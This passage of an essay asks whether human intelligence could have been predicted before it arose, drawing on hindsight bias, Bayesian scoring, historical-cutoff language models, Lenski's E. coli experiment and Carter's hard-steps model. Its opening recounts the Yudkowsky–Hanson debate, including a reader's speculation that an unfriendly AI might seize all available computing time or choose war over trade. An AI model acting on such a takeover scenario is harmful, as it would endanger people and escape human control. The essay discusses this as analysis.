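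Yudkowsky was shocked that Hanson would treat Engelbart's mouse as comparable to a larger prefrontal cortex. He expected AIs to improve mostly by rewriting their own minds. Even if several AIs traded such improvements, he argued, a human could not install a better cortical algorithm or faster neurons. He added that humans can now move genes between themselves and chimpanzees, but only because they got so far ahead first.

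This is a plausible reason why humans might fall behind AIs. Hanson replied that this might seem obvious to Yudkowsky, but it was the key point, and he was still waiting for a clear argument. He asked why one AI's discoveries would not soon spread to other AIs, and why an unfriendly AI would not use them to trade instead of going to war. One reader thought Yudkowsky was claiming only that innovations would not reach humans, even if they spread between AIs. Another reader responded to the question about trade, writing that killing people usually isn't worthwhile because it destroys their skills, which are often the most valuable thing they have. The reader added that an AI might gain more by seizing all the available computing time.

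The human case is little help with Hanson's question about a single AI. Humans as a species surpassed chimpanzees over at least hundreds of thousands of years, and no single human brain took over the world while the others stayed the same.

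## What a fair test on pre-human evidence requires

Yudkowsky's dialogue put its two observers in front of animals that had already begun to talk, lent them ideas from human science, and never asked them about any other lineage. A fairer test would settle these matters before anyone worked out an answer. It could run as follows:

1. Fix a cut-off date.
2. List the evidence an observer could have had by then.
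3. Write down the *target claim*, the exact statement about the transition that the concept has to predict, with a deadline.
4. State the concept as a rule that uses only the listed evidence.
5. Derive a probability for the claim from the rule, and show the steps.
6. Apply the same rule to *control lineages*, other groups of animals of which the claim could also have come true.
7. Score all the probabilities against what happened.

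### The date, the evidence and the claim

The date determines how much of the transition is left to predict.

| Cut-off date | What an observer could have known of our lineage | What was still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million years ago | Apes, but on the main estimates no separate human line, and no known stone tools | Everything that sets humans apart from other apes |
| 3 million years ago | Upright apes with brains of about 450 cubic centimetres and some 300,000 years of stone tools | The tripling of the brain, cumulative culture and dominance |
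| 100,000 years ago | *Homo sapiens*, with brains of modern size, fire and complex tools | Farming, industry and the spread across the planet |

Ten million years ago there were no hominins, so a concept could only have been used to make predictions about apes, or about animals in general. By 100,000 years ago most of the biological change was over. The middle date is the most useful for testing a concept about brains, because tools already existed but the brain had not yet grown.

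Listing the evidence available before the transition is difficult. An observer three million years ago could have watched living hominins, whereas we have only some of their bones and stones. Using living chimpanzees as stand-ins would bring in evidence from after the cut-off, because they have evolved for as long as we have since the two lineages split. Researchers have also searched much harder for the ancestors of humans than for those of chimpanzees, so the known fossil record already favors the human lineage.

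The wording of the claim can decide the result. "Some animal will begin to build things faster than evolution can" and "an African ape will walk on the Moon" both came true, but any sensible rule would give them different probabilities. A workable claim, set three million years ago, might be that within the next three million years one species will live on every continent except Antarctica and make tools that no member could have invented alone. This claim doesn't name the species, so a tester can ask the same question about elephants.

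The rule then has to produce a number. Suppose the rule is to count earlier lineages with large brains and see how many took over, and the observer finds fifty, none of which did. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, estimates the probability of success for the next such lineage as the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of cases plus two, which gives 1/52, or about 2 percent. The count of fifty is invented and someone could dispute the formula, but two people who applied this rule would get the same number, whereas they couldn't get one from "Brains will think of a way."

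### Who the observer is

The test needs an observer who can form concepts and weigh evidence. Such an observer could examine itself and learn that intelligence can arise, and roughly what it can do. Yudkowsky made a joke of this by having his characters overlook their own intelligence. It is simpler to treat the observer as a calculation that takes the listed evidence and the stated rule and returns a probability. A person still has to do the calculation, but nothing about that person counts as evidence.

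The rule itself may also depend on hindsight, because everyone who has formed a concept we could test knew that humans took over. In some cases this does little harm. Charles Darwin published his theory of natural selection in 1859, but an observer ten million years ago could have seen the facts behind it (animals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and more are born than can survive). A fair test can therefore admit natural selection, even though nobody had thought of it then. Economic growth is more doubtful, since economists learned about it from human economies, and an observer before humans would have had to reach the idea some other way. Cumulative culture is more doubtful still, because researchers arrived at the concept largely by asking what humans do that other animals don't.

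A concept that passes this check may still have been chosen with hindsight. An observer ten million years ago could have measured an animal's brain size, gut length, eyesight or litter size, and might have had no reason to prefer one of these measures to another. We pay special attention to brains partly because we know what human brains later made possible.

I know of no way to remove this problem completely.

 

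### Explaining what nobody could have predicted

People who know the outcome can also give good explanations that would have been useless as forecasts. TalkOrigins' *Evolution and Philosophy* describes the view, associated with Karl Popper and Carl Hempel, that explaining something means deriving it from a universal law and some premises. On that view, anyone who can explain an event could have predicted it if they had known the premises beforehand.

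The philosopher Michael Scriven argued against this in *Explanation and Prediction in Evolutionary Theory* (1959). One of his examples is paresis, a form of brain damage that only people with syphilis develop. Most people with syphilis never get it, so a doctor who knows that a patient has syphilis should predict that the patient won't develop paresis. If the patient does, syphilis is still the explanation. In another example, lightning kills one of two identical twins standing in a forest, and the survivor has children. We can explain why the survivor was the one to have children, but we couldn't have predicted which twin it would be from their fitness.

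Human evolution may be like paresis, which develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only a minority of them. Suppose cumulative culture arises only in animals with free hands, large brains and long childhoods, and rarely even in those. These traits would then help explain human success, but an observer who saw all three in a species should still have expected cumulative culture not to arise. If a concept explains well how humans took over, that is therefore weak evidence that it would have predicted the takeover.

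The test also should not require a concept to imply that human intelligence was likely to arise. A concept that implied a 5 percent chance would have done well if every rival implied 0.1 percent.

### How much hindsight distorts

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of knowing an outcome in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He had people read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how probable each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result put the probability of a British victory at 34 percent on average. Those who had read that the British won put it at 57 percent. Fischhoff told other groups that the war had ended differently. Those told that the Gurkhas won gave that outcome 38 percent, compared with 21 percent among people not told the result. For a stalemate without a peace settlement, the figures were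 48 and 32 percent.

In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome. They still rated it as more probable than people who really did not know it did. Ruth Beyth and Fischhoff also asked students to estimate the chances of various results of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. Most remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened.

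The rise from 34 to 57 percent multiplies the odds by about 2.6. If that were hindsight's only effect, it could not turn a hopeless concept into a successful one. But Fischhoff's readers only judged a passage someone else had written. A person testing concepts on human evolution also chooses the concept, the evidence and the wording of the claim, and hindsight can affect each choice.

Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1977 that hindsight bias shrank when people had to explain how a result might have turned out differently. Before deriving any probability, anyone running the test could take the same precaution by writing an account of how hominins might have remained a minor group of apes.

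### Prediction and accommodation

*Accommodation* means fitting a concept to facts already known, as opposed to predicting them. If a prediction has to come before the event, nobody can now predict the arrival of humans, and the test is impossible. But Dellsén (2025) explains in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that philosophers have mostly moved away from defining prediction by time. On the newer definition, developed by John Worrall among others, a fact can count as predicted if nobody used it to build the theory, however long people have known it. For example, astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's laws allow. Einstein's general relativity gave the right shift in 1915 with no quantity adjusted to produce it, so the shift supports the theory even though it was already known.

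Worrall also considered theories that don't specify the value of some quantity. If a researcher sets that value from the data, the data support that version of the theory over other versions, but not the theory itself. Suppose someone claims that a species takes over once its brain passes a certain size, and sets the threshold at 900 cubic centimetres because *Homo erectus* passed it. The human case is then no evidence for or against the existence of such a threshold.

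It can be hard to find out whether someone used a fact. *State of the field*, a review of the debate about prediction, retells the philosopher Michael Gardner's case of a scientist who hides that she already has her data and presents them as a prediction. Gardner thought this would be "akin to fabricating experimental results". Someone who writes a forecast today on behalf of an observer three million years ago could do much the same without meaning to.

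*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) explains why it matters whether a theory predicted the evidence or was built to accommodate it. A curve with enough bends will overfit, passing through every point on a graph, including those displaced by measurement error, and then fitting new points badly. If a scientist draws a curve using half the points and it also fits the other half, that is a sign that she has avoided overfitting. She would have no such sign if she had used all the points to draw it. The paper suggests that accommodation is defective only when it fails to guard against overfitting, for example by penalizing complicated curves.

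The arrival of humans is a single data point, and almost any concept with an adjustable part can be made to fit it. A guard against overfitting would have to account for the other concepts someone could have chosen.

### What choosing afterwards costs

Suppose the arrival of humans has a 20 percent chance under one concept and a 0.1 percent chance under its rival. By Bayes' rule, observing that arrival multiplies the odds in favor of the first concept by 0.2/0.001, or 200. Someone who began with even odds should end at 200 to 1, a probability of about 99.5 percent that the first concept is the right one of the two.

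Now suppose its author picked the concept afterwards from 200 that had seemed equally plausible. Each assigned a 20 percent chance to a different outcome. One favored elephants, another parrots, and another hominins. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the other 199 assigned humans no chance.

Someone who trusted this group as a whole as much as the rival would have given each member 1/200 of that trust. The group's probability for humans was therefore 0.2 × 1/200, or 0.1 percent, the same as the rival's. The event eliminates 199 members, and all the trust in the group moves to the survivor. But the event gives no reason to prefer the group to the rival, so the survivor ends at even odds with the rival, not 200 to 1 in its favor.

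With ten candidates instead of 200, the concept would have kept a factor of 20. The candidates include every concept its author would have been willing to put forward if events had gone another way, even those he never wrote down. Nobody can count these exactly, so the result is uncertain even when the probabilities are not. If someone had settled on a concept for unrelated reasons before thinking about human evolution, it would keep the full factor.

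### Scoring with control lineages

Suppose the concept that implied a 20 percent chance of hominins taking over is that large-brained social animals tend to take over. It must then imply the same chance for every other large-brained social lineage. If one of these did not take over, that result had a probability of 80 percent under the concept and 99.9 percent under the rival. Each such case multiplies the concept's advantage by 0.8/0.999, or about 0.8.

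After 20 control lineages, the factor of 200 falls to about 2.4. After 24, it is slightly below 1, so the evidence slightly favors the rival. A more selective concept that gave hominins 20 percent and each control 1 percent would do far better.

| Concept | Chance given to hominins | Chance given to each of 24 controls | Advantage over the rival from hominins alone | Advantage after the controls |
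|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 20% | 20% | 200 | 0.97 |
| Selective | 20% | 1% | 200 | 161 |

A concept's author can make it more selective by adding conditions. "Large brains" can become "large brains and hands", then "large brains, hands and life on open ground", until only hominins qualify. This removes the false alarms, but the author chose each condition from many possible ones after the outcome was known, so each addition makes the fit to hominins weaker evidence for the concept. A tester has to check both how many false alarms the concept produces and how much freedom its author had to choose conditions in hindsight, since a concept can pass one check and fail the other.

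The calculation wrongly treats the controls as independent. Two species of dolphin, for example, are closer to one case than two. Humans may also have stopped other lineages that would have evolved human-level intelligence later, so the claim needs a deadline that each control had time to meet. Finally, the human lineage was not drawn at random, because only members of a lineage that evolved such intelligence could ask the question.

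### Forecasters that never knew the outcome

Researchers cannot make people forget what happened, but they can build a forecaster that never learned it. Such a forecaster could be a language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Ordinary models have read about the events a tester might ask them to forecast, so their apparent foresight may be what *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) calls "memorized hindsight". *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) found signs of this when models predicted election winners from candidates' biographies and companies' risks from calls with investors.

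Models told to ignore what they know do about as badly as Fischhoff's readers did. Zhang and Stadie (2026) report in *TEMPO* that such instructions fail when the forbidden fact is causally related to the prediction. Erasing the fact doesn't help either, because it may be legitimate evidence for a later cut-off date. Zhang and Stadie instead train a model to choose its evidence by date, and reward it for accuracy only once it has stopped making claims from after the cut-off.

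The stricter method is to train a model from scratch on old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families of such models, including Ranke-4B, with cut-offs from 1913 to 1946. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes monthly model versions covering 2013 to 2024. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, one of the largest models with a historical cut-off, which was trained on English text from before 1931.

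Levine and colleagues gave talkie nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and measured how surprising each was under the model, in bits per byte of text. A 100-byte description to which the model gives a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ scores one, and a less probable description of the same length scores higher. Surprise rose for events after the cut-off, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This suggests that talkie had not learned about most of these later events. It doesn't show how well talkie could have forecast them, which would also require measuring its surprise at plausible events that never happened, as controls.

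Direct questions have produced little foresight so far. The technology news site The Decoder reports that talkie's answers expressed doubt that there would be a second world war and described 2026 as a world of steamships and railroads.

Other researchers have looked at whether a model can make a discovery from the evidence that came before it. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed testing whether a model with a 1911 cut-off could arrive at general relativity. Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and gave it physical findings such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model mostly failed, but *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on these tests, says it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the modern idea. Hla also gave it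 Einstein's thought experiment about a falling elevator, which he could pick out as important only because he knew where it led, so later knowledge can enter a test through the questions even when the training text has a cut-off.

Later facts also get into the text. Talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and Levine and colleagues found that it could give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. They attribute this to misdated documents and to later introductions or footnotes in old books. Modern software for transcribing scanned pages can also insert modern facts. Luo and colleagues traced their own model's information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to a series of volumes that a library had dated by the year the series began.

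To measure such leaks, Luo and colleagues asked several models about 1,744 events from before and after the models' cut-offs. The best-performing chat version of their own model got 6.2 percent of the earlier events right, including the year, and 0.1 percent of the later ones. The second figure is only limited evidence that little leaked in, because a model that recalls so few of the events it was meant to learn would probably also fail to recall most of what had leaked.

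Historical text is a selective record even when every date is right. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* cites psychologists who warn that surviving texts come mostly from elites. The fossil record is selective too, and the problem gets worse further back in time. Most of the text that Luo and colleagues collected comes from the nineteenth century, so a model trained only on text from before industrialization would have much less to learn from.

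No text exists from before humans arrived. The closest equivalent to a language model trained only on text from before a cut-off date would be a program trained only on measurements of fossils and tools older than that date. But people who know the outcome would have chosen where to dig and what to measure.

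## Whether the arrival of human intelligence was predictable at all

If human intelligence arose by a lucky accident, even the best possible forecaster would have given it a low probability. Before scoring any concept, we therefore need some idea of how predictable the event was.

### Whether anyone could have listed the possibilities

The most sweeping case against predictability comes from Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

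1. A physicist who predicts how a system will change starts from its *phase space*, the set of all the states it could be in. For a planet, these are its possible positions and momentums.
2. For evolution, this set would have to include the functions that parts of organisms can come to serve, because natural selection acts on what the parts do for the whole organism.
3. Nobody can list these functions in advance. A part has indefinitely many possible uses, and which of them matter depends on environments that do not exist yet.
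4. Without the list, nobody can write equations for the course of evolution.
5. Therefore no law entails the course of evolution.

Longo and colleagues illustrate premise 3 with the swim bladder, an organ that lets a fish hover in the water. On their account, it began as a lung. Water got into some lungs, leaving a sac that held both water and air, and the sac later took on a new use. Once swim bladders existed, a worm could evolve to live in them. They argue that we couldn't list every new use that parts of the human body might acquire in the next three million years, and that we wouldn't know when our list was complete.

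Premise 3 is plausible, though it is hard to prove that a list is impossible. Even if all the premises are true, it follows only that no law fixes the course of evolution in detail. A coarse forecast needs much less than such a law. An insurer can't list all the ways to crash a car but can still estimate how many drivers will crash next year. Likewise, someone could ask whether any species will be living on almost every continent by a certain date without listing the organs or habits that might get it there. The only possible answers are yes and no, so the outcomes can be fully listed in advance.

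The insurer, however, can estimate a probability from records of past crashes, and our forecaster needs some other source. The forecaster also needs terms in which to state the claim. Three million years ago, "makes tools" described something hominins already did, but before the first animals it described nothing. The argument is therefore stronger for earlier cut-off dates.

Longo and colleagues also concede that evolution is not simply random. They mention that octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved strikingly similar eyes. A forecaster who knew that evolution often repeats itself like this would have some basis for assigning a probability.

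### Contingency and convergence

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the "tape of life" to some point in the past and letting it run again. He expected a radically different history, with a vanishingly small chance of anything like human intelligence. He thought this because evolution is *contingent*, meaning that each outcome depends on a long sequence of earlier events, and a major change to any of them would have altered the result. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* describes one way this can happen. Some mutations are useful only to an organism that already has certain others, so earlier mutations affect what can evolve next.

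Simon Conway Morris, also a paleontologist, took the opposite view in *Life's Solution* (2003), whose subtitle includes the phrase "inevitable humans". He relied on *convergence*, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits. One example he gives, in *Evolution* (2010), is the tail that some microbes use to swim. The rotating motor that drives it evolved independently in bacteria and in archaea, another large group of single-celled organisms. Image-forming eyes may have evolved 40 times, according to an estimate cited in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024).

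A 2015 paper by the philosopher Russell Powell and Carlos Mariscal calls convergent evolution a "natural experiment" in its title. This description is useful because it lets us ask whether the runs of the experiment were independent. Eyes are a weaker case than the figure of 40 suggests. All of them use proteins called opsins, and their development relies on some of the same genes, which the common ancestor of these animals already had. If that ancestor got those genes by extraordinary luck, all 40 lineages benefited from the same luck.

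Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, apply this reasoning to animal intelligence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows, which separated from our line about 300 million years ago, make tools in the wild, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants separated from us about 100 million years ago and may be as intelligent as the great apes. Whales and dolphins also have complex brains but may lack the limbs to do much with tools.

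These cases are good evidence that evolution can get from a worm to a clever animal without extraordinary luck. They are much weaker evidence about the step from a clever animal to a human, because no other living lineage has taken it. Shulman and Bostrom also warn that a crow's brain might work in a way that does not scale up, much as a chess program can beat any human at chess but be useless for anything else.

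The biologist Ernst Mayr drew a pessimistic conclusion from this gap. He estimated that Earth has had some 50 billion species, of which only one evolved human-like intelligence. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied that many unlikely routes can add up to a likely result. For example, if each of Mayr's 50 billion species had an independent 1 in 50 billion chance of evolving such intelligence, the chance that at least one would do so was about 63 percent. Gould could therefore be right that nobody could have picked out our ancestors, and Conway Morris could also be right that something like us was to be expected.

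### A replay with bacteria

Nobody can rerun the history of animals, but Richard Lenski, a biologist at Michigan State University, has done something close to it with microbes. In 1988 he started twelve identical populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* in flasks with a limited supply of glucose and plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. Lenski's team froze samples every 500 generations so they could later revive the ancestors and let them evolve again.

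For about 31,000 generations, none of the twelve populations used the citrate, but then bacteria in one of them began to. Zimmer (2008), in *A New Step In Evolution*, reports that citrate users made up 0.5 percent of that population at generation 31,500 and later rose to 19 percent. The population eventually grew to several times its former size.

Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, considered two explanations for the long wait. The bacteria might have needed an extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or an ordinary mutation that worked only after certain earlier ones. Restarting evolution from frozen samples of different generations could test which was right. If the cause was a single rare mutation, bacteria from any generation should be equally likely to evolve citrate use. If the earlier mutations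 mattered, bacteria from later generations should be more likely to evolve it.

Later samples were more likely to evolve citrate use. Blount and colleagues found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, and they concluded that a mutation that made citrate use easier to evolve had appeared by generation 20,000. In *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, Blount (2011) describes the improved rate as accessible but still very low. In *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues (2015) identified an earlier mutation that was originally useful for growing on acetate, a different food, and later helped the first, weak citrate users survive.

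The other eleven populations never evolved citrate use. In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) wrote that it was still unclear why only one had done so after 30 years. In *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) dispute that the experiment demonstrates contingency but agree that no more citrate users have arisen in it.

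*Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* notes that "contingent" can mean that an event is unlikely, or that it depends on an earlier event and may be quite likely once that has happened. Lenski's experiment is mainly evidence of the second kind of contingency, which does not rule out forecasting. At generation 20,000, someone who understood the helpful mutation could have given this population better odds than the other eleven. At the start all twelve were identical, so nobody could have predicted which one would succeed.

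The same may be true of hominins. Upright walking or early stone tools may have made later changes much more likely. If so, an observer three million years ago had relevant evidence that one ten million years ago lacked. But Blount and colleagues had to restart populations and test trillions of cells to find out which populations had improved odds, and we can't restart a population of australopithecines.

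### Carter's hard steps

Lenski could have recorded the result even if all twelve populations had failed, but nobody would be here to record it if intelligence had failed to evolve on Earth. Our evidence is therefore subject to an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves in places where observers evolved. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life, or on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. In both cases, every civilization will find that evolution produced its ancestors.

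In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that we can still learn something from the timing of our arrival. Intelligence took more than four billion years to evolve on Earth, and the Sun is likely to make the planet unfit for complex life in roughly another billion. (Carter thought several billion years remained.) The time intelligence took to evolve is therefore similar to the total time the Sun allows, although there is no obvious reason why the two should match.

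Carter considered three possibilities for how long evolution usually takes to produce observers like us. If it takes far less time than a star allows, we should probably have appeared much earlier. If it takes about the same time, the match is an unexplained coincidence. If it takes far longer, most planets never produce observers, but the few that do must produce them before time runs out, and will usually do so late. Carter therefore concluded that evolution usually takes far longer, and that beings like us are rare.

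He explained the long wait by supposing that intelligence requires a number of *hard steps*. A hard step is a necessary change so improbable that its average waiting time exceeds the planet's habitable period. Suppose there are *n* of these, which have to happen in order within a period *T*, and that each has a small, constant chance *λ* per year once the previous step has happened. We can work out when they occur on the rare planets where all of them do:

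1. The chance that a step still has not happened *t* years after it became possible is e^(−*λt*). When *λT* is very small, this stays close to 1 for the whole period, so the step is about equally likely to happen in any year.
2. The chance that the steps happen in any particular set of years, in the right order, is therefore about *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ × … × *λ*ₙ, whichever years we choose.
3. On the successful planets, every ordered set of dates is thus equally likely, as if someone had thrown *n* darts at random at a line of length *T*.
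4. The darts divide the line into *n* + 1 gaps. If we bend the line into a circle and treat the join as one more randomly placed dart, no gap differs from any other, so all have the same average length.
5. The gaps add up to *T*, so the average length of each is *T*/(*n* + 1).

The values of *λ* have dropped out, so a step with an average wait of a trillion years takes no longer on the successful planets than one with an average wait of a hundred billion. Hanson compared this to picking five locks by trial and error within an hour, in an example that Shulman and Bostrom quote. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about people who open all five within the hour. In one such success, the two easy locks took less than 0.1 hours each and the other three took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours, so nobody could tell from these times which lock was the hardest.

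The last of the *n* + 1 gaps is the time left after intelligence appears, so under the model we can estimate the number of hard steps from how much longer Earth will stay habitable. If one billion years remain out of a habitable period of 5.2 billion, then *n* + 1 should be about 5.2, which suggests four steps.

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) uses dates that fit this example. Its four candidate transitions are the origin of life, cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes), sexual reproduction and human intelligence.

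| Gap | Length in billions of years |
|---|---|
| Earth becomes habitable to origin of life | 0.4 |
| Origin of life to eukaryotes | 2.0 |
| Eukaryotes to sexual reproduction | 0.6 |
| Sexual reproduction to human intelligence | 1.2 |
| Human intelligence to end of habitability | 1.0 |

The five gaps fill 5.2 billion years, so they must average 1.04 billion. The test is whether they vary as much as random placement would make them. If four points were placed at random, the longest gap would average about 2.4 billion years and the shortest about 0.2 billion. The actual figures, 2.0 and 0.4 billion, are close enough to be consistent with random placement.

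This is not strong confirmation, because researchers chose the four candidates from a longer list and disagree about the dates. They also disagree about the number of steps. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite best estimates of four to six, and one analysis in which the evidence is compatible with as many as twelve.

### Whether the steps were really hard

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took the four steps as given and used their dates to estimate how difficult they were. They started with a prior in which each step's average waiting time was equally likely to fall within any power of ten, from about five minutes up to 10¹⁹ years. They then updated on the dates, correcting for the fact that we could only have observed a case in which all four steps occurred.

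The prior gave an 18 percent probability that intelligence had more than a 1 percent chance of evolving on a planet like Earth. After the update, this probability fell to 0.03 percent, and there was an 89 percent probability that the chance was below 1 in 10²⁴. A chance that low would probably mean we are alone in the observable universe.

The dates are evidence against the idea that all four steps were quick. But, as in the lock example, we can't use them to tell a very slow step from a far slower one, so the most extreme figures depend heavily on the upper limit of 10¹⁹ years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that this limit is arbitrary. With three steps and a limit of 40 billion years, they would have given a 10 percent probability that intelligence had a better than 1 in 10 chance of arising. They consider a limit that low unrealistic, but nobody knows enough about the origin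 of life or of language to say what a realistic one would be.

Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps at all. They doubt that events which seem to have happened only once were improbable, and give two other explanations:

- **Lost evidence.** The step happened several times, but the other lineages died out and left no trace we can recognize. The ancestors of plants took in a bacterium that became the part of the cell that captures sunlight. This looked unique until biologists recognized that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. It has only three known photosynthetic species. If they had died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known.
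- **Blocked repeats.** The first lineage to take the step occupied the available niche or changed the environment, so no other could follow. Humans may have done this to Neanderthals.

They also have an answer to Carter's question about why we arrived so late. In their view, Earth became habitable for us late, because the air had too little oxygen for most of its history. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, humans need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level, and the atmosphere has reliably held that much only for the last 400 million years or so, about 9 percent of Earth's history.

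Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had anticipated the point about oxygen. They ran a version of their model in which the last two steps could not happen until conditions allowed them. Faster rates became more probable, but the model still assigned more than 60 percent of the probability to a chance below 1 in a trillion. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative requires the rise of oxygen to have been likely too, and they say nobody knows whether Earth's history was typical. They propose looking for signs of life in the atmospheres of other planets. If they are right, such signs should be common.

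I find their explanation of the delay at least as plausible as Carter's, since we know that oxygen levels changed and that large animals need oxygen. But the explanation does not show how predictable humans were. There was enough oxygen for 400 million years before any animal built a civilization, so oxygen cannot explain why this happened in the last few million years, or why it happened in apes.

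Shulman and Bostrom ask what the evolutionary record can still show if there were hard steps. They examine the argument that engineers should be able to build human-level AI because blind evolution produced human intelligence. This argument assumes that evolution did not need extraordinary luck, which our own existence can't prove. But convergent evolution makes it unlikely that such luck was needed between the first nervous systems and the brains of crows or elephants.

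Timing also limits how much luck there could have been recently. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has occurred since our split from chimpanzees, which they put at six million years ago. For example, if the fourth of four hard steps happened about now, the other three occurred at random times in the previous 4.2 billion years. The chance that any of them occurred in the last six million years is about 3 × 6/4,200, or 0.4 percent.

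One hard step remains possible, however, and it might have been the change an observer three million years ago would have had to predict.

### What one success can confirm

The earlier scoring example compared a concept that gave hominins a 20 percent chance of taking over within three million years with a rival that gave them 0.1 percent. The arrival of humans seemed to favor the first concept by 200 to 1. Whether this is right depends on how we should reason from our own existence, which philosophers dispute.

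Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a coin toss. Heads creates ten people and tails creates a thousand, each alone in a room. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random member of the people who exist. Your existence alone then gives you no reason to favor tails. Under the *self-indication assumption*, you should also favor possibilities with more people, so you should think tails is 100 times more likely than heads.

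If the self-indication assumption is right, the concept keeps its 200-fold advantage, because observers like us would be 200 times more common if the concept were true. But the assumption has strange consequences. Shulman and Bostrom show that someone who accepted it would bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, even if the biological evidence favored the opposite conclusion by a trillion trillion to one. Under the self-sampling assumption, the advantage disappears if the universe is big enough for observers to arise somewhere whether or not the concept is true, because all observers will then find that their own ancestors evolved intelligence.

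Timing can restore some of the first concept's advantage, because humans could have arrived much later. Suppose animals like the hominins of three million years ago would have lasted for another billion years, with the same chance of taking over each year. Under the first concept, 20 percent of successes would come in the first three million years. Under the rival, only about 0.35 percent would, which gives the first concept an advantage of about 57. Lowering the chance of success under the rival could never raise this advantage above about 67. Even if hominins had one chance in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the successes would be spread evenly over the billion years, so 0.3 percent of them would still come in the first three million.

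| How we reason | Advantage of the 20 percent concept |
|---|---|
| Self-indication | 200 |
| Self-sampling, counting only the fact that humans arrived | 1 |
| Self-sampling, counting the timing as well | up to about 57 |

The last figure is generous, because we chose the three-million-year cut-off knowing when humans arrived, and because no hominin species lasts close to a billion years. If such animals usually die out within a few million years, any success has to come early, and the advantage falls back toward 1.

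The arrival of humans therefore refutes a concept that implied it was impossible, but it may be only weak evidence against one that implied it was very improbable.

Other lineages are better evidence, because our existence did not depend on what happened to them. Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation as an example. If we think it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 percent or on 100 percent of planets like ours, finding it in bats should make us favor the higher figure by 100 to 1, without discounting for selection. Crows and octopuses can likewise be evidence for or against a concept about intelligence. Their failure to build civilizations is also evidence, though somewhat weaker for any lineage whose development humans may have interrupted.

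## The test applied to brain size and social learning

An observer who had never seen a human could have noticed that some animals have large brains for their size and that some learn from others. Biologists now use both facts to help explain human success, so both are worth testing. The claim to predict, proposed earlier for a cut-off three million years ago, is that within the next three million years one species would live on every continent except Antarctica and make tools that no member could have invented alone.

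### Measuring brains against bodies

Raw brain size is a poor guide to intelligence, because big animals have big brains. *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans* (Waugh and Thewissen, 2021) reports that the brains of sperm whales and killer whales can exceed nine kilograms, more than six times the weight of a human brain. In 1973 the psychologist Harry Jerison corrected for body size with the *encephalization quotient* (EQ), an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for a mammal of its weight.

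Jerison's formula for the expected brain mass is 0.12 × (body mass)^0.67, with both masses in grams. An animal twice as heavy as another should therefore have a brain only about 59 percent heavier. We can work out the EQ of the tucuxi, a small South American dolphin, from the masses that Marino, McShea and Uhen (2004) give in *Origin and Evolution of Large Brains in Toothed Whales*:

1. The animal weighs 42,200 grams, and 42,200^0.67 is about 1,256.
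2. Multiplying by 0.12 gives an expected brain mass of about 151 grams.
3. The actual brain weighs 688 grams, and 688/151 is about 4.6.

Humans score about 7. In *Cetacean Brain Evolution*, Marino (2004) gives a range of 1.02 to 3.21 for monkeys and other apes, and scores above 4 for five species of dolphin.

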